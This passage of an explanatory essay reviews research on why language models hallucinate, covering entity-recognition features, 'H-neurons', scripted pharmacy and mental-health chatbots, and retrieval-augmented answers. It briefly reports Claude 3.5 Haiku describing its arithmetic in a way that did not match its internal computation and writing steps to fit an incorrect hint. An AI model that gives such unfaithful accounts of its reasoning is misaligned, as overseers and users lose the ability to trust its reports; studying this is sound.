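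To test whether this correlation was causal, they added a multiple of a feature to the hidden state, $x+\alpha d_j$, while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B processed 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

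These additions were about twice the size of the hidden state, so they could have disturbed the model in ways that ordinary activity doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues also altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model normally relies on the feature, because nothing artificial was added.

A different feature helped predict errors. Its activity at the last token before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, counting only questions the model attempted. The same feature was active on ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire remained under investigation. It seems to represent something like "not known", but it misses far too many errors to be reliable alone.

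*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model by Anthropic. It reports that the model declines to answer by default and that features for familiar names suppress this default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an intervention on a question about Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognise. When the researchers activated the features that normally suppress the default, the model claimed that he played chess.

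### One obscure person, step by step

Martin Bartels, who helped teach the young Gauss in Braunschweig, died in 1836 in Dorpat, now Tartu in Estonia. Few texts are about him. Suppose someone asks a model where he died and it answers "Göttingen". Nobody has traced how a model answers this particular question, but the experiments suggest the following account.

In its early layers, the model combines information from the name's tokens at the last token. In the middle layers, features for familiar or unfamiliar names become active there. If the name counts as unfamiliar, the model declines to answer. However, Bartels appears in many biographies of Gauss, so his name may well count as familiar, which suppresses the refusal. In later layers, components called attention heads then copy any facts stored under the name to the position where the answer begins. If the weights don't contain his place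 of death, the most probable continuation is some German university town.

| Link in the account | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The name's last token carries facts that attention heads move to the answer | Intervention: copying internal states from one run into another | Gemma 2 |
| Different features are active on familiar and unfamiliar names | Correlation | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B |
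| The "unknown" feature leads to a refusal | Intervention | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B |
| The "unknown" feature reduces attention to the name | Intervention | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Familiar names suppress a default refusal | Intervention | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| A familiar name with a missing fact leads to an invented answer | Mostly inference from the other links | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The last link matters most for hallucination and has the least support. VentureBeat's report on the Claude study describes the failure the same way, as the model recognising a name but lacking the specific fact. This account would also explain why, in tests by Fan and colleagues, models tended to decline questions about invented works but answer wrongly about obscure real ones. But it covers only why the model answers at all, not why it says Göttingen rather than Kazan, where Bartels taught for years.

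### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked at much smaller parts of the model, searching for individual neurons whose activity predicts errors. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers inside a layer, and Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 of them. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, usually fewer than one in a thousand, are the "H-neurons".

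On new trivia questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the resulting detectors were correct 70% to 84% of the time across six models. Detectors built from the same number of random neurons were correct 56% to 68% of the time. Even randomly chosen neurons therefore carry some information about errors, which is a reason not to call the H-neurons the location of hallucination.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to follow misleading documents, give up correct answers when challenged, comply with harmful requests, and accept false premises, such as the one in a question about the colour of cats' feathers. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to do what the prompt asks even when the result is untrue or unsafe. The trend had exceptions. For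 instance, as the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B first became more likely to give in to a user's doubts and then less likely.

The four tests give evidence about compliance, but none measures wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions, the errors that the neurons were chosen to predict. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They switched off the neurons they had found in two models and measured accuracy on 500 questions with each of five random seeds.

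| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

If H-neurons cause errors, switching them off should raise accuracy, but it lowered accuracy slightly in both models. Cavus and colleagues still take the result as support for a causal role, because the drops were statistically significant and random neurons in the same layers didn't reproduce them. That interpretation seems too generous, since intervening on random neurons in MedGemma raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from switching off the H-neurons.

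The drop doesn't refute the original paper either. The re-test counted refusals as wrong, so a less compliant model could lose accuracy just by refusing to answer more often. It also selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, while Gao and colleagues intervened only on those with positive weights. Some of the neurons it switched off may therefore have been associated with correct answers.

The selection also isn't unique. If two neurons almost always rise and fall together, the penalty makes the probe keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample of questions could reverse the choice. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 selected neurons correlated strongly (above 0.7 in absolute value) with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69, measured as the number of shared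 neurons divided by the number in either set. For example, two sets of eight neurons with five in common have an overlap of 0.45.

The detection result held up in the re-test, where the AUROC for Gemma was 0.81 on trivia questions and 0.97 on biomedical questions. The small set of neurons is useful for detection, but a different small set would probably work about as well.

### Other subjects and other models

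A general signal of hallucination should work on subjects that the probe wasn't trained on. The H-neuron detectors, trained only on trivia, correctly classified 66% to 76% of answers to biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, five of the six detectors were correct 72% to 97% of the time, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B was correct only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Cavus and colleagues selected separate sets of neurons using trivia, biomedical and web-search questions. No neuron appeared in all three sets, but detectors trained on one kind of question always did better than chance on the other two.

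*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found much less transfer between tasks. It tested five models on six kinds of task: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and software vulnerabilities. Detectors had an average AUROC of 0.78 when trained and tested on the same task, but 0.56 when the tasks differed. The paper concludes that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that each area of knowledge has its own.

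The tasks differ in what counts as a hallucination as well as in subject. In the finance task, a model labels the sentiment of a sentence, and any wrong label is a "hallucination". If a model calls nearly every sentence positive, its errors are mostly the neutral and negative sentences, and a probe could find them by recognising neutral and negative wording. Such a probe would be useless for trivia, but its failure there would be little evidence about whether invented facts share a signal. Orgad and colleagues reported that ordinary probes also transferred poorly between data sets, except where the tasks needed similar skills. These results are evidence against a single signal for all errors, but not against a shared signal for errors in recalling facts.

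The same feature has different coordinates in different models, so a LOTUS detector trained on one model performed badly on another, with AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.64. Sharma and colleagues used unlabeled paired answers to learn a translation from one model's coordinates to the other's. With this translation, the AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.06 below that of a detector trained directly on the second model. The two models are similar in size, and the test used the same two question sets for training and transfer, so the result is little evidence that a detector would transfer to a much larger model or a new subject.

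### Reasoning errors, false beliefs and missing facts

Bartels's account doesn't apply when a model goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3, because the error involves no name or missing fact. Probes may still detect such errors, since those of Obeso and colleagues, trained only on invented names and similar details, also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. But Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors did little better than chance at finding a model's mistakes about software vulnerabilities, even when trained on that task (an average AUROC of 0.59). Even when a probe detects a wrong answer in mathematics, it doesn't identify which step went wrong or why.

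Errors of recall also have more than one cause. The myth that Edison alone invented the light bulb, for example, doesn't come from an unfamiliar name or a missing fact. The "known" feature should be active on "Edison", so the mechanism that prevents invented answers wouldn't stop the model from repeating the myth.

The labels in most experiments can't separate these cases because they only mark answers right or wrong. Researchers also choose their training errors in very different ways:

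- Gao and colleagues used questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten. These could be firm false beliefs or complete gaps, or questions that another wording would have solved.
- LOTUS trains only on questions for which at least one of ten answers was right, so the model had some access to the correct answer.

For any one model, a question whose wrong answers were used to train the first kind of detector could not have been used to train the second, yet both papers describe their method as detecting hallucinations. Labeling errors with the rewording test by Kim and colleagues, who found that hidden states were the best uncertainty signal for confabulations, would help. Orgad and colleagues took a step in this direction by showing that hidden states can predict some types of error, including whether a model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. They also found cases in which a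 probe could pick out the right answer from the hidden states although the model usually gave a wrong one, so in those cases, at least, the model wasn't missing the knowledge.

### The model's own account of an error

If asked why it said Bartels died in Göttingen, the model might reply that it confused him with Gauss, which is plausible because Gauss did die there. But the model generates this reply by the same next-token process as the mistake, and nothing in that process requires the reply to match the computation that produced "Göttingen".

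Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic with its internal computation. The model correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described the school method of carrying the one, but its internal features had estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When given a hard problem with an incorrect hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps to fit. A user reading those steps would think the model had derived the result.

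A model's answers to simpler questions about its knowledge are also unreliable. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various names. It favoured "yes" even for unknown names, although its internal features distinguished them from known ones. Adding the "known" feature made the model favour "yes" slightly more, so these features affect what it reports, but not enough to make the report accurate.

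A model's stated confidence can still be useful, however the model produced it, because anyone can check its calibration. The model's explanation of a particular error is much harder to check, and without measurements from inside the model, a user should treat it as another unverified answer.

### How much have researchers explained?

The strongest evidence that hallucinations are partly explained comes from interventions. Researchers can make a model decline a question about a famous player or invent a profession for a stranger by changing a few identified features, which shows that those features affect the model's answers. The mechanism also appears in models from different developers, and two separate lines of work suggest that its parts form before post-training. The features for names in Gemma were identified with sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they controlled refusals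 in the chat model. Gao and colleagues' detectors, trained on finished assistants, also worked on the corresponding base models. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' proof that errors arise in pretraining, though they don't test the proof's assumptions about rare facts.

Most of this evidence concerns refusals, which are easier to explain than errors. Researchers can use the "unknown" feature to explain why a model declined to discuss "Michael Joordan", but they cannot yet predict which German town it will name for Bartels. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments used small open models or one commercial model from 2024, and nobody outside the developers can repeat them on the current systems from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

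The case for this account is convincing on the narrower question of when a model attempts an answer about a named person or thing, but the case against it seems stronger for hallucination as a whole. An experiment on the names that Ferrando and colleagues discarded would help reconcile the two. The model got some facts right about these names, but too few for them to count as known. These are people like Bartels, whose names may be familiar to the model even though it lacks most facts about them. If the account is correct, the model should invent answers most often when the "known" feature is active and no rewording of the question brings out the fact.

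## Systems that choose from a fixed set of answers

When a user asks where Martin Bartels died, a language model has to produce the name of a town. A program with a fixed answer set only has to pick a stored answer, so its operator can read every possible answer before anyone asks a question. But the operator can't know in advance which answer a particular question will get.

### How the program finds a match

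Suppose a pharmacy sets up such a program to answer questions from the public. Two neural networks turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. One encodes the caller's question $x$ as $h_x$, and the other encodes each stored answer $y$ as $h_y$. The score of a pair is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

$$S(x,y)=h_x\cdot h_y=\sum_i h_{x,i}\,h_{y,i}$$

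The program picks the answer with the highest score and returns it if the score reaches a threshold $\theta$. Otherwise it declines to answer or passes the question to a person.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A caller asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and the first network encodes her question as (0.9, 0.4).

| Stored answer about | Vector | Score |
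|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.92 |
| Paracetamol with warfarin | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.77 |
| Opening hours | (−0.6, 0.3) | −0.42 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the caller gets the right answer. If the pharmacy had never written that entry, the best remaining score would be 0.77, so the program would decline to answer. With a threshold of 0.7, it would instead give her the answer about paracetamol.

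*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google trained networks of this kind on about 300 million pairs of e-mails and replies. Training used up to 50 pairs at a time and adjusted the networks so that each e-mail scored higher with its own reply than with the other replies in the batch. In a test with one real reply and 99 random ones, the best version ranked the real reply first 52% of the time.

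The stored answers don't change between questions, so the program can encode them once and reuse the vectors. Google also tried a network that reads the e-mail and the reply together. With the same batch size, it was 49% accurate, against 48% for the network with separate vectors, but it had to run once for every stored reply, which took five times as long as Google's existing system. The final version with separate vectors took 1% as long as the existing system.

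This kind of training only compares replies to the same e-mail, which makes it hard to set a threshold that works across questions. Henderson and colleagues note that adding the same amount to all the scores for one e-mail doesn't change the training penalty, so a score of 0.8 could be a good match for one question and a poor match for another. An operator has to choose the threshold using test questions, including many that have no stored answer, or train a separate model to decide when to answer, as Google did.

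### From e-mail replies to health advice

Google's Smart Reply offered three short replies under an incoming e-mail, and the user could send one with a tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, which used a network that could have written its own replies. But replies such as "your the best!", "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone" may be quite probable under a network trained on real e-mail. Google therefore made a list of acceptable replies and allowed the network to choose a word only if it continued one of them. A system that predicts the next word can therefore have a fixed answer set, as long as it can't produce a reply outside the list.

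Smart Reply's list started with a few million common sentences. A program grouped them by purpose, such as thanking or declining, and people checked whether the leading sentences in each group belonged there. They couldn't check whether the sentences were true, because a reply like "It's printed" is true only if the user has printed the document. Users had to judge that themselves, and they could ignore all three suggestions. Smart Reply appeared for only about 11% of messages, but it helped with 10% of all replies sent from phones in Google's Inbox app.

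People's replies vary too much for any list to contain them all. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once. The Good–Turing reasoning that Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays implies that more than 40% of new replies would not appear in the sample. Many of these are presumably rewordings of common replies, so a list can cover the purpose of far more replies than it can match word for word. On a typical day, Smart Reply suggested about 12,900 different sentences from 376 groups.

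Developers of chatbots for general conversation were less selective about which replies went on the list. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a chatbot typically chooses from every reply in its training conversations. People wrote those replies, but nobody approved them for the chatbot to use. In one of the conversations, a participant mentions an eight-year-old son who collects bugs, and a chatbot that reused the line would be claiming to have a son.

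In health care, developers wanted much more control. *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World* (Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) explains that most chatbots for sensitive subjects use replies written by people because a language model's output is never fully predictable. Its examples include chatbots for HIV counselling and quitting smoking. The review *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* likewise found that most mental-health chatbots in earlier reviews relied on predefined responses or static data.

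Scripted designs have remained in use since language models became widely available. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, tested one in a trial with 285 participants. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports a test of another, a 30-minute session for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. Many of these chatbots follow rules or menus instead of comparing vectors, but they also return only text that someone wrote beforehand.

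### Which errors remain

If people have approved every entry and the program returns entries unchanged, users can receive only approved text, although it may not correctly answer their question. This holds no matter how badly the program matches questions to entries.

The program can return the wrong entry. Suppose a caller asks how many 400 mg ibuprofen tablets he can take in a day, and the program returns the entry for 500 mg paracetamol tablets, "Adults can take up to eight tablets in 24 hours." Eight of his tablets would contain 3,200 mg, well over the usual limit of 1,200 mg for ibuprofen bought without a prescription. If the entry began "For 500 mg paracetamol tablets", he could notice the mistake. Entries should therefore name their subject, even if this sounds repetitive.

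An entry can also be false from the start or become false later. In 2013, EU regulators advised against codeine for children under 12, so a 2012 entry that allows it for a ten-year-old would now be dangerous. The program would return it as reliably as any other entry until someone changed it.

A true entry can mislead because of something the caller didn't mention. The paracetamol entry is correct for a healthy adult, but a caller who is also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol could follow it and take an overdose. A pharmacist would probably ask about other medicines first. A scripted program can include that question too, but only if its writers thought of it.

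Whether these errors are hallucinations depends on the definition:

| What the caller gets | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paracetamol limit, after asking about ibuprofen | No | Yes, faithfulness | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| The outdated entry on codeine | No | Yes, factuality | No | Yes | Yes |
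| The correct paracetamol limit, without a warning about the cold remedy | No | No | No | No | No |

In the table, the stored answers count as the source under Ji and colleagues' definition and as the training data under Bang and colleagues'. An entry counts as a claim about whatever the caller asked. Without that assumption, the first error would be a true statement about paracetamol, and Kalai and colleagues' definition wouldn't cover it. Someone could also object that the word "hallucination" doesn't apply because the program generates no text, but that wouldn't change the danger to a caller who takes eight ibuprofen tablets.

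None of the five definitions covers the missing warning, the error that checking the entry alone is least likely to reveal. A chatbot called Tessa, designed to help prevent eating disorders, made a similar mistake. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* reports that a user told Tessa she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa's reply began, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The sentence is harmless in itself, and a reviewer who read it in a list would probably approve it.

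*Ethical Challenges* takes replies like this as evidence that Tessa wasn't truly rule-based, and notes that the chatbot included a proprietary AI algorithm. The algorithm may have produced the reply, but the reply isn't good evidence that it did, since a purely scripted program can also return stock encouragement at the wrong moment. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, by Tessa's designers, describes writing the basic conversations and then refining them after seeing what users typed, which is the step that could reveal such a mistake.

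### A thousand questions to a pharmacy

The usefulness of a fixed answer set depends on its coverage as well as its errors. Suppose the pharmacy's helpline gets 1,000 questions, and its answer set has a suitable entry for 700 of them.

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 630 | 35 | 35 | 700 |
| Not covered | 0 | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All | 630 | 65 | 305 | 1,000 |

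The helpline invents no text. It answers 63% of the questions correctly and 6.5% wrongly, and leaves 30.5% unanswered. The 65 wrong answers are 9.4% of the answers it gives. Artificial Analysis calculates its hallucination rate as a share of the questions not answered correctly, which would be 17.6% here.

Better matching could add at most 70 right answers, because the other 300 questions have no suitable entry. Answering more than 70% of the questions correctly would require writing new entries.

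The pharmacy can also change the threshold. The third row below repeats the result above, and the other rows show what might happen at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 652 | 348 | 0 | 35% |
| Low | 650 | 165 | 185 | 20% |
| Medium | 630 | 65 | 305 | 9% |
| High | 520 | 17 | 463 | 3% |

Without a threshold, every uncovered question gets a wrong answer, because some entry always has the highest score. Raising the threshold from low to medium is worthwhile, since the helpline loses 20 right answers and avoids 100 wrong ones. Raising it from medium to high loses 110 right answers and avoids only 48 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than about 2.3 right answers do good. That is surely true for questions about doses, but it may not be for questions about opening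 hours. The pharmacy could use a different threshold for each subject, and it would need enough staff to take the calls that the program declines.

Declining a question is also a problem if the user has nobody else to ask. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025) compared two chatbots on questions that callers had put to a clinic in Melbourne. Both were built on GPT-3.5 and had the same instructions and medical information, but one could answer only from that information. Both wrote their own sentences, so the study did not test matching, but it does show that limited coverage can be a disadvantage.

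The restricted chatbot couldn't answer 24 of the 192 questions. Experts rated 69% of its answers correct, counting the refusals as incorrect, compared with 85% for the unrestricted one. Without those 24 questions, the figures were 79% and 84%. Experts therefore rated about 94% of the unrestricted chatbot's answers to those 24 questions correct. By refusing them, the restricted chatbot gave up about 23 correct answers and avoided only one or two incorrect ones. The chatbots ran on different platforms, which could explain some of the remaining gap. The restricted chatbot scored slightly higher for safety (98% against 96%).

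### Why writing more entries gets harder

At first, a few new entries can cover many questions, because callers ask about the same things. Combinations are harder to cover. If the pharmacy wants an entry for every pair of drugs among 50, it needs

$$\binom{50}{2}=\frac{50\times49}{2}=1{,}225$$

entries. For every group of three, it needs

$$\binom{50}{3}=\frac{50\times49\times48}{6}=19{,}600.$$

At ten minutes each, the pairs would take about 200 hours to write and the triples nearly 3,300 hours, or close to two years of full-time work. With 100 drugs, there would be 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Separate answers for children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease would multiply these numbers.

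Many triples could share an answer, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which ones. Checking each pair of drugs isn't always enough. For example, doctors often prescribe an ACE inhibitor for blood pressure together with a diuretic, but adding ibuprofen to the two can damage the kidneys. A program that assembled its answer from the entries for the three pairs would return a combination of sentences that nobody had approved as a whole.

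The pharmacy must also keep the entries up to date. If the advice on one of the 50 drugs changes, someone has to review the 49 pairs and 1,176 triples that include it.

New entries can also make matching harder, because the program has more wrong entries to choose from. A question about warfarin probably belongs with the warfarin entry if there is only one, but if there are 49, the program has to distinguish between entries that may differ in a single drug name. Some questions that used to get the right entry may then get a similar but wrong one, so the pharmacy needs to repeat its old tests whenever it adds entries.

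### Comparisons with systems that write their own replies

Early comparisons favoured selection, at least for pleasant conversation. In *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018), people chatted with programs about topics from the encyclopedia and found those that selected replies significantly more engaging than those that generated them. The generating programs that drew on Wikipedia text scored higher for knowledge, measured by how many words their replies shared with the start of the topic's Wikipedia article. Like ROUGE, this measure doesn't test accuracy.

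*ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) had people compare whole conversations in which programs played a character. A program that selected its replies beat all those that generated theirs on engagement, which the paper calls surprising because most researchers were working on generation. *Augmenting Transformers with KNN-Based Composite Memory for Dialogue* (2020) explains such results by noting that people had written the selected replies, so they lacked the mistakes programs made when composing sentences. But the generating program in that paper sounded more human than the selecting ones in conversations about Wikipedia topics.

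The results changed when researchers adjusted how the programs generated text. Roller and colleagues asked people which of two chatbots they would rather talk to for a long time. When each chatbot conversed with itself, 67% preferred the one that selected its replies to the one that generated them. Further tests showed that people found the generated replies too short. When a larger generating chatbot had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, 83% preferred it to the same chatbot without a minimum.

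With that minimum in place, the preference reversed, and 71% preferred the generating chatbot. This time people had talked to the chatbots themselves, so length wasn't the only difference between the two tests. Still, the result suggests that the earlier preference for selection was partly a preference for longer replies. Both chatbots were also tiny by current standards, with 256 million parameters in the selecting one and 90 million in the generating one. None of these studies graded replies for truth, so they offer no evidence about which method hallucinates less.

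Smart Reply users clicked on suggestions from Henderson and colleagues' program 4% more often than on those from the network it replaced. Both systems chose from the approved list, so the result compares two ways of scoring the same replies and is not further evidence in favor of selection.

A fairly direct recent comparison is a trial of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to either a scripted version or one in which a language model wrote some of the replies. The trial took place in late 2023 and lasted two weeks for each participant.

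| Average or share | Scripted | Partly generated |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sense of a bond with the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User's problem described back correctly | 69% | 98% |
| Days of use | 9 | 10 |
| Sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Messages exchanged | 342 | 267 |

The main difference is in the third row. Woebot asked users about their problem, described it back to them and asked whether it had understood. Users of the scripted version said no about three times in ten. A script can describe only the problems its writers expected, so it seems to have lacked a fitting description in those cases, though the trial didn't test the cause.

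People were nevertheless about equally satisfied with both versions, and they exchanged more messages with the scripted one, either because they enjoyed the conversation or because they had to correct its misunderstandings. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, and the company that makes Woebot ran it. The generated version also kept much of the script and checked the model's replies before showing them, so the result doesn't apply to a language model used on its own.

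Campellone and colleagues then reviewed all 2,207 generated replies. None broke the rules against medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions. They conclude that no safety-related hallucination occurred, but their review didn't cover whether the replies were true. One reply that passed told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Campellone and colleagues call this reply undesirable, and a clinician would be very unlikely to approve it for a script.

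Many of the errors in a selecting system come from matching a reply to what the user said, and a comparison of writing quality alone leaves that step out. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), for example, compared replies from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with prepared human replies at 23 points in a dialogue. The dialogue followed a single planned path, so the right human reply for each turn was already set. A caller to the pharmacy would not follow such a path, so the system would have to select each reply itself.

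Repetition is the most familiar complaint about fixed replies. Başar and colleagues warn that users may leave after one session when a chatbot repeats itself. They describe an HIV counselling chatbot whose developers made it sometimes skip its best match at random to avoid this. That adds variety, but it seems a bad trade for medical questions, because users sometimes get the answer that the program ranked second.

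More recent studies of real use disagree about how much people mind. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* found that repetition and misunderstandings annoyed users and made them less willing to continue, but it had only 30 participants, 12 of whom never used the chatbot. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with a scripted chatbot, but its figures come from a user survey, which people who gave up on the chatbot may have been less likely to answer. Someone who wants a single fact about a medicine may never notice that the program repeats itself.

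### Checking the entries and the matches

People can check every answer in a fixed set, which is the clearest advantage of using one. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* lists the number of messages in each module of the chatbot Tess. Five of the modules, on subjects such as diet and distorted thinking, have 174 messages altogether, which a clinician could read in an afternoon.

With a fixed set of answers, the amount of text to check also doesn't grow with the number of users. In the Woebot trial, 81 people received 2,207 generated replies in two weeks, and two reviewers read each one afterwards. At the same rate, 81,000 people would receive about 2.2 million, while the amount of text to check in the scripted version would stay the same. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a trial of two chatbots that generate their replies, lists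 the lack of control over what the chatbots tell people as a limitation.

When a caller gets a wrong answer, the pharmacy can trace it to its entry. If each entry has a number, an author, a date and a source, a log can show that the caller received entry 412, which a named pharmacist last checked in March. Once the pharmacy corrects the entry, every later caller who receives it gets the corrected version. A language model that names the wrong town has no comparable record, because no single part of its weights contains the sentence.

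The pharmacy can also search the list of answers to find out whether the right one was missing or the program failed to select it. For a language model, the rewording test by Kim and colleagues gives only indirect evidence of this. If the list has an entry on ibuprofen, the program failed to match the question to it, and adding more example questions may help. If not, someone has to write the entry.

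The reason the matching failed is often much harder to find. In Henderson and colleagues' program, each vector has 500 numbers, which are no easier to interpret than a language model's hidden states. An engineer can confirm that the ibuprofen question scored 0.77 with the paracetamol entry and 0.74 with the right one, but can't tell from the numbers which words in the question were responsible.

Someone who reads every entry therefore hasn't checked every answer. The set may have 1,000 entries, but callers can phrase their questions in countless ways, and an answer is safe only if the entry suits the question. The pharmacy can measure how often the matching fails on past questions, but it can't test every future question. A menu of buttons makes the match easy to trace, because the caller chooses the entry. But a caller whose question isn't on the menu may press the closest button.

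## Experiments with designs between free generation and fixed answers

If a pharmacy's written entries cover only 70% of its callers' questions, it has options between writing thousands more entries and letting a language model answer from its weights. The model can write freely from documents that a search supplies, attach a citation to each claim, join quotations together, fill in a name from an approved list, or only pick which approved answer to return. Each successive design gives the model less room to invent something, but also less room to fit the answer to the question.

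### Where a retrieval-augmented answer can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model still writes every word, but the system first searches documents for passages and puts the best few into the prompt. The search usually compares vectors, as the pharmacy's program does to find approved answers. Many systems also search for words that the question and the passage share.

Suppose a visitor asks the tourist office in Braunschweig when the last tram to the station leaves on a Sunday. The office has a page with the current timetable, which gives 23:10 for Monday to Saturday and 22:40 for Sundays. The answer can go wrong at four points.

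| What should happen | What can go wrong | What the visitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds a timetable | It finds none, perhaps because the page is an image | A refusal, or a time from the model's weights |
| It finds the current timetable | It finds last year's | "22:55", which used to be right |
| The model reads the Sunday row | It reads the weekday row | "23:10", half an hour too late |
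| The model writes only what the page supports | It adds a detail | "22:40, and you can buy a ticket on board" |

The first two faults lie in the search, so a better language model won't necessarily fix them. Missing documents may also be one reason methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of confabulations in tests by Kim and colleagues. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) adds that an error can come from the interaction between search and generation, for example when a marginal passage causes the model to answer wrongly.

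One answer can contain several faults. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a request to Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search returned a real court order, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in about 900 words. The model then credited the order to Wilgarten and called it notable, with a link to the real case. Judge Brinkema wrote the order, and it has been cited only once outside the case's own history.

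### A curated source against the open web

The choice of documents can matter as much as how the model uses them. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested this with 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered them under three conditions: with pages from the cancer information service of Japan's National Cancer Center, with the top ten Google results, and with no documents. Medical professionals write the service's pages and review them before publication.

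Half the questions came from the service's own pages and half from Yahoo! Answers posts about subjects the service doesn't cover. Every prompt told the model to say if it didn't know the answer.

| Source and model | Covered questions answered (of 31) | Of these, hallucinated | Uncovered questions answered (of 31) | Of these, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer service, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | – |
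| Cancer service, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| None, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

For the two models combined, 4% of the answers based on the cancer service contained a hallucination, compared with 28% of those based on Google and 39% of those with no source. The paper's figure for Google is 18% because it is a percentage of all the questions, including those the chatbot declined to answer.

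Web search helped only on the covered questions, where 12% of the answers based on Google contained a hallucination, against 44% of the answers without a source. On the uncovered questions the figures were 45% and 34%, so search didn't help and may have done harm, although the numbers are small. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both chatbots that searched Google recommended turkey tail, a claim without good evidence. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the websites contained misinformation, but they didn't check them. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, a chatbot that accurately repeats a bad website isn't hallucinating, although it still misinforms the patient.

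The cancer service's chatbots had a low error rate, but they left many questions unanswered. They declined all 31 questions that the service's pages didn't cover, and GPT-4 also declined nine that the pages did answer. The researchers chose the even split between covered and uncovered questions, so we can't tell from the experiment what share of real patients would go without an answer. One author classified most of the replies and consulted a physician about doubtful ones. The researchers also defined hallucination broadly, counting hedged statements that could cause medical harm.

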